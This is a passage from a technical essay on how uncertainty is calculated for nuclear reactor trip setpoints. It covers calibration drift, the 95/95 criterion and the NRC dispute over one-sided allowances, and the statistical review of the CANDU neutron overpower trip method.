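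Combining a bounding value with other errors under a square root can still understate the total error, because the method assumes that large errors will rarely coincide. If the ventilation fails and the heat makes the transmitter read low by the full 27.5 psi, only 3.9 psi of the 31.4 psi allowance remains for the other six errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, their sum will exceed 3.9 psi in the dangerous direction about 30 percent of the time. A channel set at 1015.6 psig would then trip late, and redundant transmitters in the same hot room could all read low. This doesn't show that the example is unsafe, because the heat might not last long and the true effect is probably smaller than the bound. But the independence assumption needs the most careful checking for the largest term.

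### Does drift accumulate or partly cancel?

Manufacturers often state drift for a shorter period than the plant leaves between calibrations. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter with a specified drift of 0.25 percent of span per 6 months, which has to run for 24 months. NRC staff and the industry have discussed two ways to extend the figure:

if drift continues in one direction: 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 percent

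if each period is independent: √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5 percent

In the first case drift grows in proportion to time, and in the second it grows in proportion to the square root of time. The two answers move further apart as the interval between calibrations gets longer. Babcock & Wilcox assumes that drift is random and uses the square root.

Neither answer is right for every instrument. A transmitter's output will probably keep drifting in the same direction if a part is ageing steadily or the oil that transmits the pressure is slowly leaking out. If the changes come from many small disturbances, they will partly cancel. Engineers can't tell these cases apart from the manufacturer's single figure, but they can from calibration records. At each calibration, technicians record the output before and after any adjustment. The drift over an interval is the value before adjustment at its end minus the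 value after adjustment at its start.

If the average drift across many transmitters in those records is clearly above or below zero, part of the drift is a bias and belongs outside the square root. If the spread after 24 months is about four times the spread after 6 months, drift is accumulating linearly. If it is about twice as large, the periods look independent. A plant that has always calibrated every 24 months can't make this comparison, but it doesn't need to extrapolate because it can measure 24-month drift directly.

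The group average can hide steady drift in individual instruments. If half the transmitters drift upwards every year and the other half drift downwards at the same rate, the average drift is zero even though each instrument drifts linearly. The engineer therefore also has to check whether each transmitter tends to drift in the same direction over successive intervals. The temperature at each calibration matters too because, as NuScale points out, a change in room temperature between two calibrations can look exactly like drift.

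NRC staff have generally accepted drift estimates based on statistical prediction. Trozzo and colleagues make their smaller allowance conditional on plants regularly reviewing calibration data and confirming that drift is random and independent of calibration error. Their report was a preliminary study for a design that wasn't final, so this had to be confirmed later. NuScale allows for 30 months of drift, which is its 24-month fuel cycle plus 25 percent.

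The NRC also cites a footnote in the 2018 ISA standard, according to which the cautious estimate depends on how an engineer will use it. A larger estimate is cautious when setting the allowance between the analytical limit and the limiting trip setpoint, but a smaller one is cautious when checking during calibration whether an instrument is working properly, because a wide tolerance could hide a fault.

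The dispute over drift matters less when the other errors are large. If the NRC's transmitter replaced the one in the mPower example, its drift over 24 months would be 11 psi on the linear assumption and 5.5 psi on the random one. The total loop uncertainty would then be 30.3 or 28.7 psi, a difference of only 1.6 psi. Without the large environmental term, the totals would be 12.7 and 8.4 psi, so the linear assumption would give a total about 50% larger.

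### The margin that nobody calculates

Babcock & Wilcox adds a final margin of 55 psi, which is 5 percent of span and 1.75 times the total calculated uncertainty. The company says this margin allows for rounding errors and the initial assumptions in the calculation. Rounding to the nearest psi can't account for much of it, so nearly all of it must cover the assumptions, such as the absence of any bias. The company doesn't say how much it allows for each assumption.

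With this margin, the nominal trip setpoint is 86.4 psi below the analytical limit, which is 34.6 psi more than the 51.8 psi that simple addition gives. Wrongly assuming that the seven errors are independent would therefore pose little risk at the example's nominal setpoint. But the margin is discretionary, and an operator who needs more room between normal operation and the trip could reduce it. The 31.4 psi can't be reduced unless the engineers redo the calculation.

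In the 2012 revision, which answered questions from the NRC, Babcock & Wilcox says that the margin must be at least as large as the as-found tolerance, which is 15.1 psi for this channel. In the same passage, it says that the margin may be very small or zero when the setpoint is close to normal operating pressure. These statements conflict because the as-found tolerance is never zero for a real instrument. The stricter one has the clearer purpose, which is to keep expected drift from carrying the setpoint past its limiting value.

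NuScale has the same minimum, but in its sample calculations it only rounds the setpoint to a whole number in the cautious direction. Trozzo and colleagues instead start from the distance between the analytical limit and the nominal trip setpoint, subtract the calculated uncertainty, and check that the remainder, which they call the margin, is positive.

Engineers choose the margin by judgement, so they can often move the setpoint closer to the limit by reducing the margin than by improving the instruments. For mPower, cutting the margin to its minimum would raise the nominal trip setpoint by 39.9 psi, compared with 16.3 psi from proving that the environment has no effect on the transmitter.

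## What does the 95/95 criterion assure?

Each of the seven allowances in the mPower calculation should cover about 95 percent of the errors of its kind. Engineers have to estimate that coverage from test data, often with only a few readings. They use the 95/95 criterion, as accident analysts also do, to calculate how much to add to the allowance to make up for the limited data.

### Ten transmitters

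Suppose an engineer tests ten pressure transmitters of one model and finds these errors, in psi:

+2, −1, +3, −4, 0, +1, −2, +5, −3, −1

The errors in the sample have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2.79 psi. If those values also held for the whole population, and the errors followed a bell curve, 95 percent of errors (the first 95 in the criterion) would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or ±5.5 psi. The population, as NRC staff explain in their 2015 draft guide, consists of every possible error of this kind, so nobody can measure all of it.

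The second 95 allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. Ten other transmitters would have given a different standard deviation, and about 5 percent of samples of ten give a value less than 61 percent of the true one. With such a sample, a multiplier of 1.96 would give a band that holds about three quarters of the population or less. To guard against this, an engineer assumes that the true standard deviation is nearly two thirds larger than the measured one, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.2. Allowing for uncertainty in the average of the ten readings raises it to about 3.4.

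The multiplier falls as the readings accumulate:

| Number of readings | Multiplier for a 95/95 band | Allowance if the measured standard deviation is 2.79 psi |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.1 | ±14.2 psi |
| 10 | 3.4 | ±9.5 psi |
| 30 | 2.55 | ±7.1 psi |
| 100 | 2.23 | ±6.2 psi |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | ±5.5 psi |

The 95 percent confidence describes how often the method works. If many engineers each tested ten transmitters and calculated a band this way, about 95 percent of them would get a band that holds at least 95 percent of the population. The confidence is not the probability that the ±9.5 psi band is one of these, because that particular band either holds 95 percent of the population or it doesn't.

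Statisticians call such a band a tolerance interval. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which shows where the average probably lies. For these ten readings, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average is only ±2.0 psi, and four of the ten errors fall outside it. A setpoint has to allow for individual errors, so an engineer who used the confidence interval would leave far too small a margin. In NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021), an anonymous commenter asks which interval the agency wants, and the staff reply that the 2018 edition of ISA's setpoint standard requires a tolerance interval.

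The multipliers work only if the errors follow a bell curve and the readings are a random sample. If all ten transmitters came from one production batch, or the engineer tested a single transmitter ten times in an afternoon, the readings would probably vary less than the population, and the table cannot correct for that. Wilks's formula does not assume a bell curve, but it needs at least 59 readings. With ten, the engineer could be only 40 percent confident that the largest error seen exceeds at least 95 percent of the errors in the population.

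### One side or two?

The limiting trip setpoint lies one total loop uncertainty away from the analytical limit. If that allowance covers 95 percent of errors, 5 percent are larger. Half of those make the channel trip early, which does no harm to the barrier, and the other half make it trip late, so the chance of a late trip from measurement error is 2.5 percent. In draft replies to public comments, also written in 2015 and never issued, NRC staff point out that this requires only a symmetrical distribution, not a bell curve.

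Some reactor vendors and operators argued that this was stricter than necessary. They reasoned that if the criterion allows 5 percent of errors to fall outside the bound, all 5 percent could be late trips. On a bell curve, a one-sided bound lies 1.645 standard deviations from the mean instead of 1.96, which makes the allowance 16 percent smaller. In the mPower channel, the total loop uncertainty would fall from 31.4 to 26.3 psi, and the limiting trip setpoint would rise by 5 psi.

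*GEH Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1141* (Head, 2014), from the reactor vendor GE Hitachi, distinguishes between two uses of 95/95. One concerns how well the engineer knows the instrument's error, and the other concerns how far the setpoint should be from the analytical limit. An engineer could know the error perfectly and still place the setpoint any number of standard deviations from the limit, so knowing the error doesn't determine the distance. Head added that the company's approved method and safety analyses had always aimed for a 95 percent chance of tripping in time, and that the NRC's own statistics handbook recommends one-sided bounds when a variable approaches a limit from one direction.

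NRC staff replied that instrument errors are given as plus-or-minus figures, so the total calculated from them is also two-sided. ISA's standard required the full total between the setpoint and the analytical limit, and the NRC had endorsed that provision for roughly thirty years. The staff denied that the agency had ever required a particular probability of tripping in time, whether 95 or 97.5 percent. In their view, the 2.5 percent was a consequence of the standard's formula. They conceded that a multiplier of 1.645 would give a 95 percent chance of a timely trip, and that the agency had accepted some one-sided setpoints based on the details of each case. They did not intend to reopen those decisions.

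Head is right that knowing the size of an error doesn't determine how much risk to accept. The staff's reply is mainly about the text of the standard, and § 50.36 gives no probability that would settle the question. The staff also made the practical objection that many of the same commenters had complained they could not show their data met 95/95. An operator in that position has weak grounds for using the criterion to reduce the allowance.

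The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided multiplier also matters less than the amount of data. With ten readings, the one-sided multiplier is about 2.9, 14 percent below the two-sided 3.4. Testing twenty more transmitters would cut the two-sided multiplier by 25 percent, if the standard deviation stayed the same.

### One calculation, two conclusions

A reactor doesn't rely on a single channel. Many designs have four and trip when any two of them call for it, so the trip is late only if at least three channels are late. If each channel has a probability p of being late, and their errors are independent, then:

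probability of a late trip = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

For the one-sided setpoint, p is 0.05 and the result is about 1 in 2,080. For the two-sided setpoint, p is 0.025 and the result is about 1 in 16,300.

Head expressed these probabilities as a 99.95 percent chance of tripping in time against 99.99 percent, and called the improvement insignificant. The NRC staff instead divided one failure probability by the other and found that the one-sided setpoint made a late trip about 7.85 times as likely, an increase they considered "too large for casual acceptance".

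Head also calculated how much the larger allowance would increase the chance of a needless shutdown. He assumed that each channel had a 10 percent chance of a spurious trip when the plant was at the top of its normal range. Moving the setpoint 0.315 standard deviations closer to that range would raise the figure to 16.7 percent. With four channels and two needed to trip, the chance of a needless shutdown would rise from 5.2 to 13.2 percent. A plant with plenty of operating margin would see almost no change. In the mPower example, the setpoint is more than four standard deviations above the normal range.

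The four-channel figures also depend on the channels having independent errors, which transmitters in the same hot room may not have. If all four share exactly the same error, four channels are no better than one, and the chance of a late trip is 1 in 20 for the one-sided setpoint and 1 in 40 for the two-sided one. The ratio between these chances falls from 7.85 to 2, but the difference grows from about 0.04 percentage points to 2.5. Head's reason for calling the difference insignificant therefore fails when the redundant channels give the least protection.

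### The fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.105

This argument was part of a larger dispute over the NRC's guide to setpoints, whose third revision dated from 1999. In June 2014 the NRC published a draft of the fourth revision, with Paul Rebstock as technical lead, and received more than 600 comments from 11 organisations and individuals. Besides raising the one-sided question, commenters objected that 95/95 data were hard to obtain and that the multipliers for small samples could push some setpoints into the normal operating range.

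In the 2015 replies, NRC staff called 95/95 "a desirable goal rather than a necessary condition" and let engineers use the best available data if they documented their reasons. But the staff did not relax their position on the setpoint's distance from the analytical limit. If the full allowance caused too many needless trips, their revised draft advised operators to consider better instruments, more accurate test equipment or more frequent calibration.

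The NRC then abandoned the draft because ISA was about to make large changes to its standard. ISA published the new edition in 2018, and in August 2020 the NRC issued a second, much shorter draft guide that endorsed it without exceptions. The final guide followed in February 2021. According to the NRC, earlier editions explained how to combine the errors in a channel but gave no criterion for how large each random allowance should be. The 2018 edition requires each random allowance to meet the 95/95 criterion.

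The new guide did not clearly settle the one-sided question. Two anonymous commenters raised it again in 2020, citing the earlier objections of NuScale and GE Hitachi. The NRC answered that ISA's committee had considered the issues raised about the first draft, and that GE Hitachi's representatives had taken part. It did not say whether the target is 95 or 97.5 percent. It did trace the 95/95 criterion for setpoints to 10 CFR 50.68, a rule meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction in stored fuel. That rule sets an upper limit on reactivity, and only errors in one direction can breach it, so the precedent fits Head's reading better than the staff's earlier one. In the same reply, the NRC argued that the criterion gives reasonable assurance in combination with redundant channels. Head also made this argument, and it has the same weakness if the channels share an error.

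Rebstock disagreed with the second draft and filed a nonconcurrence, the NRC's formal procedure for an employee who objects to a document. The agency's notice attached to his supporting papers mentions "two specific aspects" of the draft but doesn't name them. One of the papers is titled "95/95 and SSS", and the 2015 draft uses SSS for single-sided setpoints, so one of his objections was probably to the treatment of those setpoints. An anonymous commenter who cited the nonconcurrence understood it as a call for a stricter requirement than 95/95. The NRC reviewed the nonconcurrence internally and concluded that the draft needed no changes. After another commenter complained that most of the papers Rebstock cited were not public, the agency agreed to release them.

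### When data are scarce

Some errors are expensive to measure because the test may ruin the equipment. For example, to find out how a transmitter behaves in hot steam and radiation, a manufacturer has to expose one to those conditions. Head notes that such tests may use only one sample. One reading is not enough to calculate a standard deviation, so no multiplier can turn it into a 95/95 allowance.

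Engineers can use a bounding value instead, but must then decide how to combine it with the statistical terms. Head proposed that a conservative, properly justified bounding value could count as three standard deviations. The other terms in a setpoint calculation represent about two, so the engineer would multiply the bounding value by two thirds before squaring it. Commenters suggested treating the largest error observed in a small test the same way. NRC staff agreed that the largest error was a sensible starting point, but noted that it depends on chance conditions during the test. They wanted engineers to use it unchanged unless a quantitative analysis supported a different value.

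The arithmetic supports the staff on small tests. In a normal distribution, 99.73 percent of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Without other evidence, an engineer would need about 1,100 readings to be 95 percent confident that the largest error observed is at least as large as 99.73 percent of all errors in the population. Head's proposal is stronger when a value is based on physical reasoning or long operating records as well as a test.

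The number of standard deviations a bounding value is taken to represent can matter more than the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided multiplier. The environmental allowance in the mPower channel is a bounding value of 27.5 psi. If the engineers treated it as three standard deviations, it would enter the calculation as 18.3 psi, and the total loop uncertainty would fall from 31.4 to 23.8 psi. Using the one-sided multiplier instead would lower the total only to 26.3 psi.

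The 2018 standard counts a documented bounding value as a 95/95 term, which rules out the reduction by a third. According to a comment that the NRC accepted, engineers should not claim to have too little data on drift or reference accuracy. Plants can gather data on both from routine calibration.

The rule is practical, but a total that includes a bounding value is a 95/95 figure partly by convention, because nobody has calculated the confidence for that term. The true coverage may be higher than 95 percent if the engineer chose a generous bound, or lower if the test missed the worst conditions.

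### What the probability leaves out

The 2.5 percent applies only when an accident has driven the measured variable to the analytical limit and the channel is set exactly at the limiting trip setpoint. A more cautious setting reduces it. The mPower channel's nominal setpoint is about five and a half standard deviations from the analytical limit, so the choice between 1.645 and 1.96 hardly matters there.

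The figure also assumes that the equipment works. In a footnote to the 2015 draft, NRC staff explain that their probabilities cover only uncertainty in the trip point, and equipment failures and software errors add to them. For example, if a channel had a 1 percent chance of being broken when needed, its chance of failing to trip in time would rise from 2.5 to about 3.5 percent.

With four channels, faults that affect all of them matter most. A commenter asked the NRC to address software that could disable several channels at once. The agency replied that such failures were outside the guide's scope unless they affected the total loop uncertainty, and it also excluded cyber attacks. These hazards can outweigh measurement error, and engineers have to analyse them separately. Suppose all four channels run the same software, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when needed. That is higher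 than the 1 in 16,300 chance that measurement errors alone make a two-sided setpoint trip late. With the software fault included, the one-sided setpoint would be about 3.6 times as likely to fail as the two-sided one, instead of 7.85 times.

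## When can plant-specific analysis justify a less cautious setpoint?

The mPower transmitter measures the pressure that the analytical limit refers to. Other trips protect a quantity that no instrument measures, so their setpoints also depend on a model of the plant. An operator can argue for a less cautious setpoint by improving the model or the statistics, without changing the instruments. Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power, which run nuclear stations in Ontario, made this argument for the neutron overpower trip in their reactors. The Canadian regulator commissioned an independent review of their method, so many of the arguments for and against it are public.

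### An ageing reactor

Their reactors, of the Canadian CANDU design, hold the fuel in 380 or 480 horizontal tubes called fuel channels, and pumps push coolant through each one. If a fuel channel produces too much power, the liquid touching the fuel boils away, which is called dry-out, and the fuel can overheat. The power at which dry-out may begin is the fuel channel's critical power. The overpower trip has to act before any fuel channel reaches its critical power during a slow loss of regulation, an accident in which the control system lets the power of the whole core gradually rise.

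Neutron detectors sit at fixed places in the core, in three groups called logic channels. In the usual arrangement, the reactor trips when at least one detector in every group reaches the setpoint. O'Hagan (2013), in *OPG/BP 2010 EVS Methodology for Calculation of NOP Trip Setpoint*, the review for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), relates the readings to dry-out through an ideal setpoint:

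ideal setpoint = margin to dry-out × limiting detector reading

The margin to dry-out is the smallest ratio of critical power to actual power among all the fuel channels. The analyst takes the highest reading in each of the three logic channels, and the lowest of these is the limiting reading. Suppose the fuel channel closest to dry-out produces 6.0 megawatts and has a critical power of 7.5 megawatts, so the margin is 1.25. If the limiting reading is 100 percent, the ideal setpoint is 125 percent, because a uniform 25 percent rise in power brings that fuel channel to dry-out just as the reading reaches 125 percent.

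As the reactor ages, the tubes slowly widen and more of the coolant flows around the fuel instead of through it, so critical powers fall. If the critical power falls from 7.5 megawatts to 7.2, the ideal setpoint drops to 120 percent. The operator then has to lower the real setpoint too, which brings it closer to normal readings, and eventually has to reduce power to avoid needless trips. *An Engineering Primer on Extreme Value Statistics* (Novog, Hoppe and colleagues, 2009) states that with ageing the traditional analysis predicts consequences that "may prohibit full power operation". Some of the primer's authors worked for the two companies.

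In *Darlington NGS Reactor Operation with Flux Tilt Impact on Neutron Overpower Protection*, Oslinger and Attia found that a nominal setpoint of 126.0 percent adequately protected the Darlington station even when power was tilted towards one side of the core by up to 20 percent. The result depended on how operators recalibrated the detectors after the tilt.

### Variation and ignorance

The ideal setpoint changes from day to day. Operators refuel a few channels at a time, which leaves local variations in power called ripples. Control actions produce broader patterns, called flux shapes. But the installed setpoint is fixed, so on some days it will be lower than it needs to be and on others it may be too high.

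Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatory, meaning that the quantity itself varies from one occasion to the next. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about something that has a definite value. For example, each fuel channel has one true power at any moment, but operators know it mainly from a computer code that is slightly inaccurate. More data or a better code can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing aleatory uncertainty requires changing how the plant runs.

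The traditional method mixed the two. Blake and Attia describe SIMBRASS, a simulation program that Ontario stations had used for over 20 years to set these trips. It sampled the uncertain quantities from assumed distributions and, for each draw, calculated the setpoint that would trip the reactor just in time. The analyst then chose a setpoint low enough to trip the reactor in time in, say, 98 percent of the draws.

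O'Hagan (2016), in *Application of Bayes Method in Evaluation of ROP/NOP Trip Setpoint*, finds two faults in this. One is that a single percentage doesn't show how certain the estimate is. Suppose the simulation gives a 96 percent chance of tripping in time. The true figure could almost certainly be 96 percent, or there could be an 80 percent chance that the trip always works and a 20 percent chance that it works only four times in five, which also averages 96 percent. Someone who requires success in at least 95 percent of accidents should accept the setpoint in the first case, but in the second could be only 80 percent sure that it meets the requirement.

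His other objection is to the distributions themselves. The code's answer is the true value plus an error, so analysts tried to recover the true value by subtracting a random error from the answer. Suppose true powers vary with a standard deviation of 3 percent and the code's errors have one of 2 percent. The code's answers then vary by √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 percent. Subtracting a new random error raises the spread to √(3.6² + 2²) = 4.1 percent instead of reducing it to 3 percent. The simulated core is therefore more uneven than the real one, and the calculated setpoint will probably be too low.

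Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power proposed treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Paul Sermer and Fred Hoppe set out the method, known as EVS 2010, in a report for the consultancy AMEC NSS. It was designed to meet the 95/95 criterion, which here means 95 percent confidence that the trip will come before dry-out in at least 95 percent of slow losses of regulation. The first figure covers ignorance and the second covers variation.

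### The error of a maximum

Extreme value statistics (EVS) is the study of the largest or smallest member of a set. It matters here because the trip must protect whichever fuel channel is closest to dry-out, and the analyst doesn't need to know which channel that is.

Novog and colleagues explain the effect with identical systems whose measurements are equally likely to be too high or too low. One measurement has a 50 percent chance of exceeding the true value. The higher of two has a 75 percent chance, and the highest of ten has a 99.9 percent chance (1 − (1/2)¹⁰). Taking the maximum makes an overestimate more likely without making any instrument more accurate.

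The same reasoning determines the size of the allowance. Suppose several fuel channels each produce exactly 6,000 kW, and a code calculates each channel's power with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 100 kW. The analyst wants to correct the highest calculated power so that, with 95 percent confidence, the result is no lower than the true maximum.

| Number of equally powerful fuel channels | Average error of the highest calculated power | Correction needed for 95 percent confidence |
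|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Add 164 kW |
| 2 | 56 kW too high | Add 76 kW |
| 10 | 154 kW too high | Subtract 65 kW |
| 100 | 251 kW too high | Subtract 189 kW |

An analyst who adds 164 kW to the highest of ten calculated powers, as if only one fuel channel mattered, is therefore about 230 kW more cautious than the criterion requires. The two companies hoped to recover this extra margin. Novog and colleagues report that the technique had earlier brought large gains in operating margin and reactor power when it was used to show that fuel channels were within their licensed power limits.

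The gain depends on how many fuel channels are close to the maximum. If nine of the ten actually produce 5,600 kW, errors almost never raise their calculated powers above that of the tenth, and the chance that the highest calculated power is high enough falls back to 50 percent. CANDU cores suit the technique because fuelling engineers avoid peaks, so many fuel channels have similar powers.

The independence of the errors matters just as much. If the code makes the same error for every fuel channel, the analyst has to add the full 164 kW for ten channels, just as for one. If half the error variance is shared and half is independent, the analyst adds about 25 kW for ten channels instead of subtracting 65 kW.

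For the trip setpoint, the analyst has to follow the errors through several maxima and minima at once. Errors in the fuel channel calculations tend to make the smallest margin look too small, which is cautious. Errors in simulated detector readings tend to make the highest reading in each logic channel look too high, and that raises the calculated setpoint. Holliday, Phan and Nainer (2009), in *Compliance Strategy for Statistically Based Neutron Overpower Protection Safety Analysis Methodology*, describe the industry's calculation, which in simplified form is:

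required setpoint = smallest margin to dry-out × limiting detector reading ÷ (1 + allowance for ignorance + allowance for variation)

With the earlier margin of 1.25, allowances totalling 8 percent give a setpoint of 115.7 percent, and allowances totalling 5 percent give 119.0 percent. The statistical treatment alone would recover most of the setpoint reduction caused by the hypothetical ageing.

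### What the review tested

O'Hagan, a statistician at Sheffield University, asked whether the theory was correct and whether the method was fit for purpose. He found no fault with the mathematics, but the theory requires numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the size and correlation of the code's errors. He wanted to see what happened when analysts had to estimate them.

O'Hagan also asked of the second 95 percent, "95% of what occasions?" Ripples can reasonably count as random, but a flux shape results from what the operators and control system are doing. Suppose there are ten equally likely flux shapes. If the trip works 99 percent of the time in nine of them and 60 percent in the tenth, it works in 95.1 percent of accidents. That meets a 95 percent criterion averaged over all the shapes, but not one applied to each shape separately. EVS 2010 was designed for the averaged criterion,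 although O'Hagan noted that a simpler version of its theory could handle the stricter one. He thought the industry only partly understood this choice.

O'Hagan tested EVS 2010 on simulated reactors because he could calculate the correct setpoint for them, whereas nobody knows it for a real reactor. In each of three benchmark problems, the computer repeatedly generated imperfect data of the kind an operator would have and used EVS 2010 to calculate a setpoint. It then counted how often the setpoint was too high to protect against 95 percent of accidents. The target was no more than 5 percent of the time.

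The simplest test had no maxima or minima. EVS 2010 missed the 5 percent target in several tests, but the consequences were slight. When a setpoint was too high, it usually failed in under 6 percent of accidents instead of 5 percent. A Bayesian method that O'Hagan wrote for comparison generally made better use of the data, at least when its assumptions were correct.

The second problem was to estimate the maximum power of any fuel channel. Here the bound could be too low instead of too high. In one test with correct assumptions and 100 sampled core states, EVS 2010 gave an inadequate bound 14.2 percent of the time, and those bounds failed in 29.3 percent of cases on average. In one test where analysts assumed larger code errors than the true ones, almost 100 percent of the bounds were inadequate. O'Hagan's new Bayesian method did worse than EVS 2010 on this problem. Four variants of the traditional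 approach never gave an inadequate bound, but they were even more cautious than EVS 2010.

The third problem was as close to the real overpower trip as O'Hagan could make it. Apart from some tests in which someone had accidentally entered an unrealistic value, EVS 2010 stayed within the 5 percent target, often with no failures in thousands of simulated data sets. These tests are the most relevant evidence, but there were fewer of them because each took so much computing. They covered only one reactor configuration, and the "true" core states were outputs of computer codes.

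O'Hagan drew nine principal findings from this work, two favourable and seven unfavourable:

1. The theory is sound, and a tolerance limit is the right framework for this kind of risk.
2. In the great majority of tests, EVS 2010 gave at least the protection it promised.
3. The theory is so complex that it is hard to see why the method behaves as it does.
4. It relies on assumptions that may not hold, in particular that ripples and flux shapes are independent.
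5. It assumes simple patterns of code error, whereas the real correlations may be complicated, and little is known about the effect of getting them wrong.
6. Analysts have to estimate constants that the theory treats as known, and a 2011 revision made only an ad hoc allowance for errors in the estimates.
7. Even a modest overestimate of the code's errors can make the setpoint too high unacceptably often.
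8. Some changes move the average setpoint closer to the correct value while making the results more scattered, so a larger change could leave too many of them unsafe.
9. The setpoints are usually lower than necessary. This provides a cushion against the other problems, but the cushion may shrink as operators collect more data.

The seventh finding is surprising because overstating an error makes ordinary setpoint calculations more cautious. The example with equally powerful fuel channels shows how it can do the opposite. An analyst who thinks the standard deviation is 125 kW when it is really 100 kW will expect the highest calculated power to exceed the true power by more than it does, and will subtract too much. With ten fuel channels, the corrected figure is then too low about 10 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and with a hundred channels, about 40 percent of the time. This is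 only a simplified account of what may have gone wrong in EVS 2010, because O'Hagan did not trace the cause inside it.

In some comparisons, a more accurate code gave an average setpoint further from the correct value. An operator might then lose margin by improving its code, and a safety rule should not discourage such improvements.

The review also found fault with the traditional method. O'Hagan called such methods "superficially statistical" and said that they matched no valid procedure for drawing conclusions from data. The regulator therefore had to choose between a familiar method that looked safe in tests but had no sound basis, and a better-founded one that occasionally behaved in ways its developers couldn't explain. O'Hagan concluded that EVS 2010 had potential, but that anyone who wanted to use it would have to show that it worked for their application.

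He suggested three ways to provide that assurance. Mathematicians could try to prove that the odd behaviour would never matter, though he thought this unlikely to succeed. AMEC NSS could modify the method. It sent him an early draft of a modification days before he finished, but he said the regulator should treat any such version as new and test it just as rigorously. Finally, an operator could keep EVS 2010 and repeat the realistic tests with data from its own reactor.

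### The regulator's own calculation

CNSC staff, writing with O'Hagan, took up the idea of testing each application. *Testing and qualification of confidence in statistical procedures* (Serghiuta, Tholammakkil and colleagues, 2014) concludes that detailed benchmark tests aimed at a particular application "might provide the necessary confidence" in a statistical method. The two companies and AMEC NSS helped develop and run the tests.

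The CNSC also wanted to check proposed setpoints independently, and O'Hagan designed a model for this in 2016. It calculates how often the trip would fail at a given setpoint and how uncertain that frequency is. An outer loop picks possible values for the quantities the analyst is unsure of, such as the size of detector drift. For each set of values, an inner loop simulates many accidents and counts how often the trip comes in time. If the trip's success rate is at least 95 percent in 970 of 1,000 passes through the outer loop, the analyst can be 97 percent sure that the setpoint meets the 95 percent target.

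This calculation is Bayesian because it assigns probabilities to quantities that are fixed but unknown. A frequentist calculation, the main alternative, would not assign such probabilities and would produce a confidence interval instead. O'Hagan considers either approach legitimate in general but thinks a frequentist version would be extremely difficult for this trip. The Bayesian approach requires the analyst to choose starting probabilities and a model of how the core varies. Results that depend on maxima and minima can be sensitive to those choices, so his design includes several alternative models for comparison.

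While working through the equations, O'Hagan noticed that a disturbance in the core might be large enough to risk dry-out before total power rises at all. None of his sources had mentioned this case explicitly, so he added equations to cover it. Independent analysis can find such a case, but no amount of extra sampling in the original model would have revealed it.

*Application of Bayes Method in Evaluation of ROP/NOP Trip Setpoint* (Serghiuta, Tholammakkil and colleagues, 2017) reports on the algorithms for the regulator's software, which was meant to verify the setpoints that operators proposed for ageing reactors. The software would therefore serve as a check on the operators' own calculations rather than a replacement for them.

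### Two other responses

A setpoint based on realistic inputs is valid only while the plant resembles those inputs. Holliday and colleagues, who worked for the two companies and AMEC NSS, proposed to collect station data periodically and compare the averages and spread with those assumed in the analysis. The data would include coolant temperature, pressure and flow, how much the tubes had widened, and how often each core state occurred. If any of these had shifted in an unsafe direction, engineers would recalculate the effect on the setpoint.

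This approach deals well with variation in the plant but poorly with gaps in engineers' knowledge of it. Holliday and colleagues acknowledge that operators can monitor only what they can measure. Operators can't measure the errors of the computer codes, and engineers would revise their estimates of those errors only when research or some discovery showed that the estimates were wrong. Yet O'Hagan found that EVS 2010 was most sensitive to these errors.

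Laratta (2013), in *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error*, argued that both sides were solving the wrong problem. Analysts need a large allowance for errors in simulated detector readings only because they fix the setpoint in advance. The real detectors give continuous readings, which the trip circuit could use to adjust the setpoints.

In Laratta's scheme, the detector with the highest reading gets the maximum setpoint and the others get proportionally lower ones. Suppose the maximum is 125 percent and two detectors read 100 and 80 percent. Their setpoints would be 125 and 100 percent, so a uniform 25 percent rise in power would trip both. With a fixed setpoint of 125 percent, the second detector would not trip until power had risen 56 percent. More detectors would therefore contribute to protection, and he claimed the scheme could also handle faster and less uniform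 accidents.

The proposal would make better use of information that the plant already has, but it still depends on a model. Laratta has to assume that the ratio between the margin to dry-out and the highest detector reading is the same in the simulation as in the reactor, and this could stop being true as the core ages. A moving setpoint also needs extra circuitry, which can fail. If all three logic channels used the same highest reading, one faulty detector could affect all three.

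It is unclear what the CNSC decided about EVS 2010, or which method supports the current overpower setpoints. The pressure for more output has continued. According to CNSC's *Bruce Power's Request to Increase Reactor Power Limits* (2026), Bruce Power asked in August 2025 to raise the limits on reactor and fuel channel power at both of its Bruce stations, and CNSC staff recommended that the Commission agree. In a 2026 record of decision on a Bruce Power request, the CNSC treats the legal question as whether the company is qualified and will make adequate provision for protection when it operates in the new way. Like § 50.36 in the United States, this test specifies a required outcome and leaves the choice of statistics to the safety case.

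### Margin from better measurement

American operators have had an easier time with a simpler claim, that their error in measuring power is smaller than the 2 percent Appendix K allows for. If they justify a smaller allowance, they can use it instead and ask to raise licensed power to match. The industry calls this a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate.

Suppose a reactor is licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, and its accident analysis assumes 3,060 to allow for error in measured power. If the operator installs a better flow meter and shows that this error is at most 0.4 percent, it can ask to run at 3,060 ÷ 1.004 = 3,048 megawatts. The accident analysis still starts from 3,060 megawatts, and the plant gains 1.6 percent in output. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania made this kind of change in 2017.

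The operator also has to check the trip setpoints, because many of them are percentages of licensed power. An analytical limit of 118 percent of 3,000 megawatts is 3,540 megawatts, which is only 116.1 percent of the new licensed power. If the operator left the percentage unchanged, the trip would act at a higher power than the analysis assumed. Correcting the percentage leaves the reactor running closer to its trip, because the operator has used the better meter's smaller error to raise output.

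In 2023 the NRC evaluated a method that relies more on calculation, called data reconciliation. It came from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body. A plant measures flows, temperatures and pressures at many points, and the readings should be consistent with the conservation of mass and energy. They never agree exactly, so the method adjusts them until they do, changing the least certain readings most.

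A case with only two estimates shows the benefit. If independent estimates of reactor power have errors of 1 percent and 0.75 percent, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives a combined error of:

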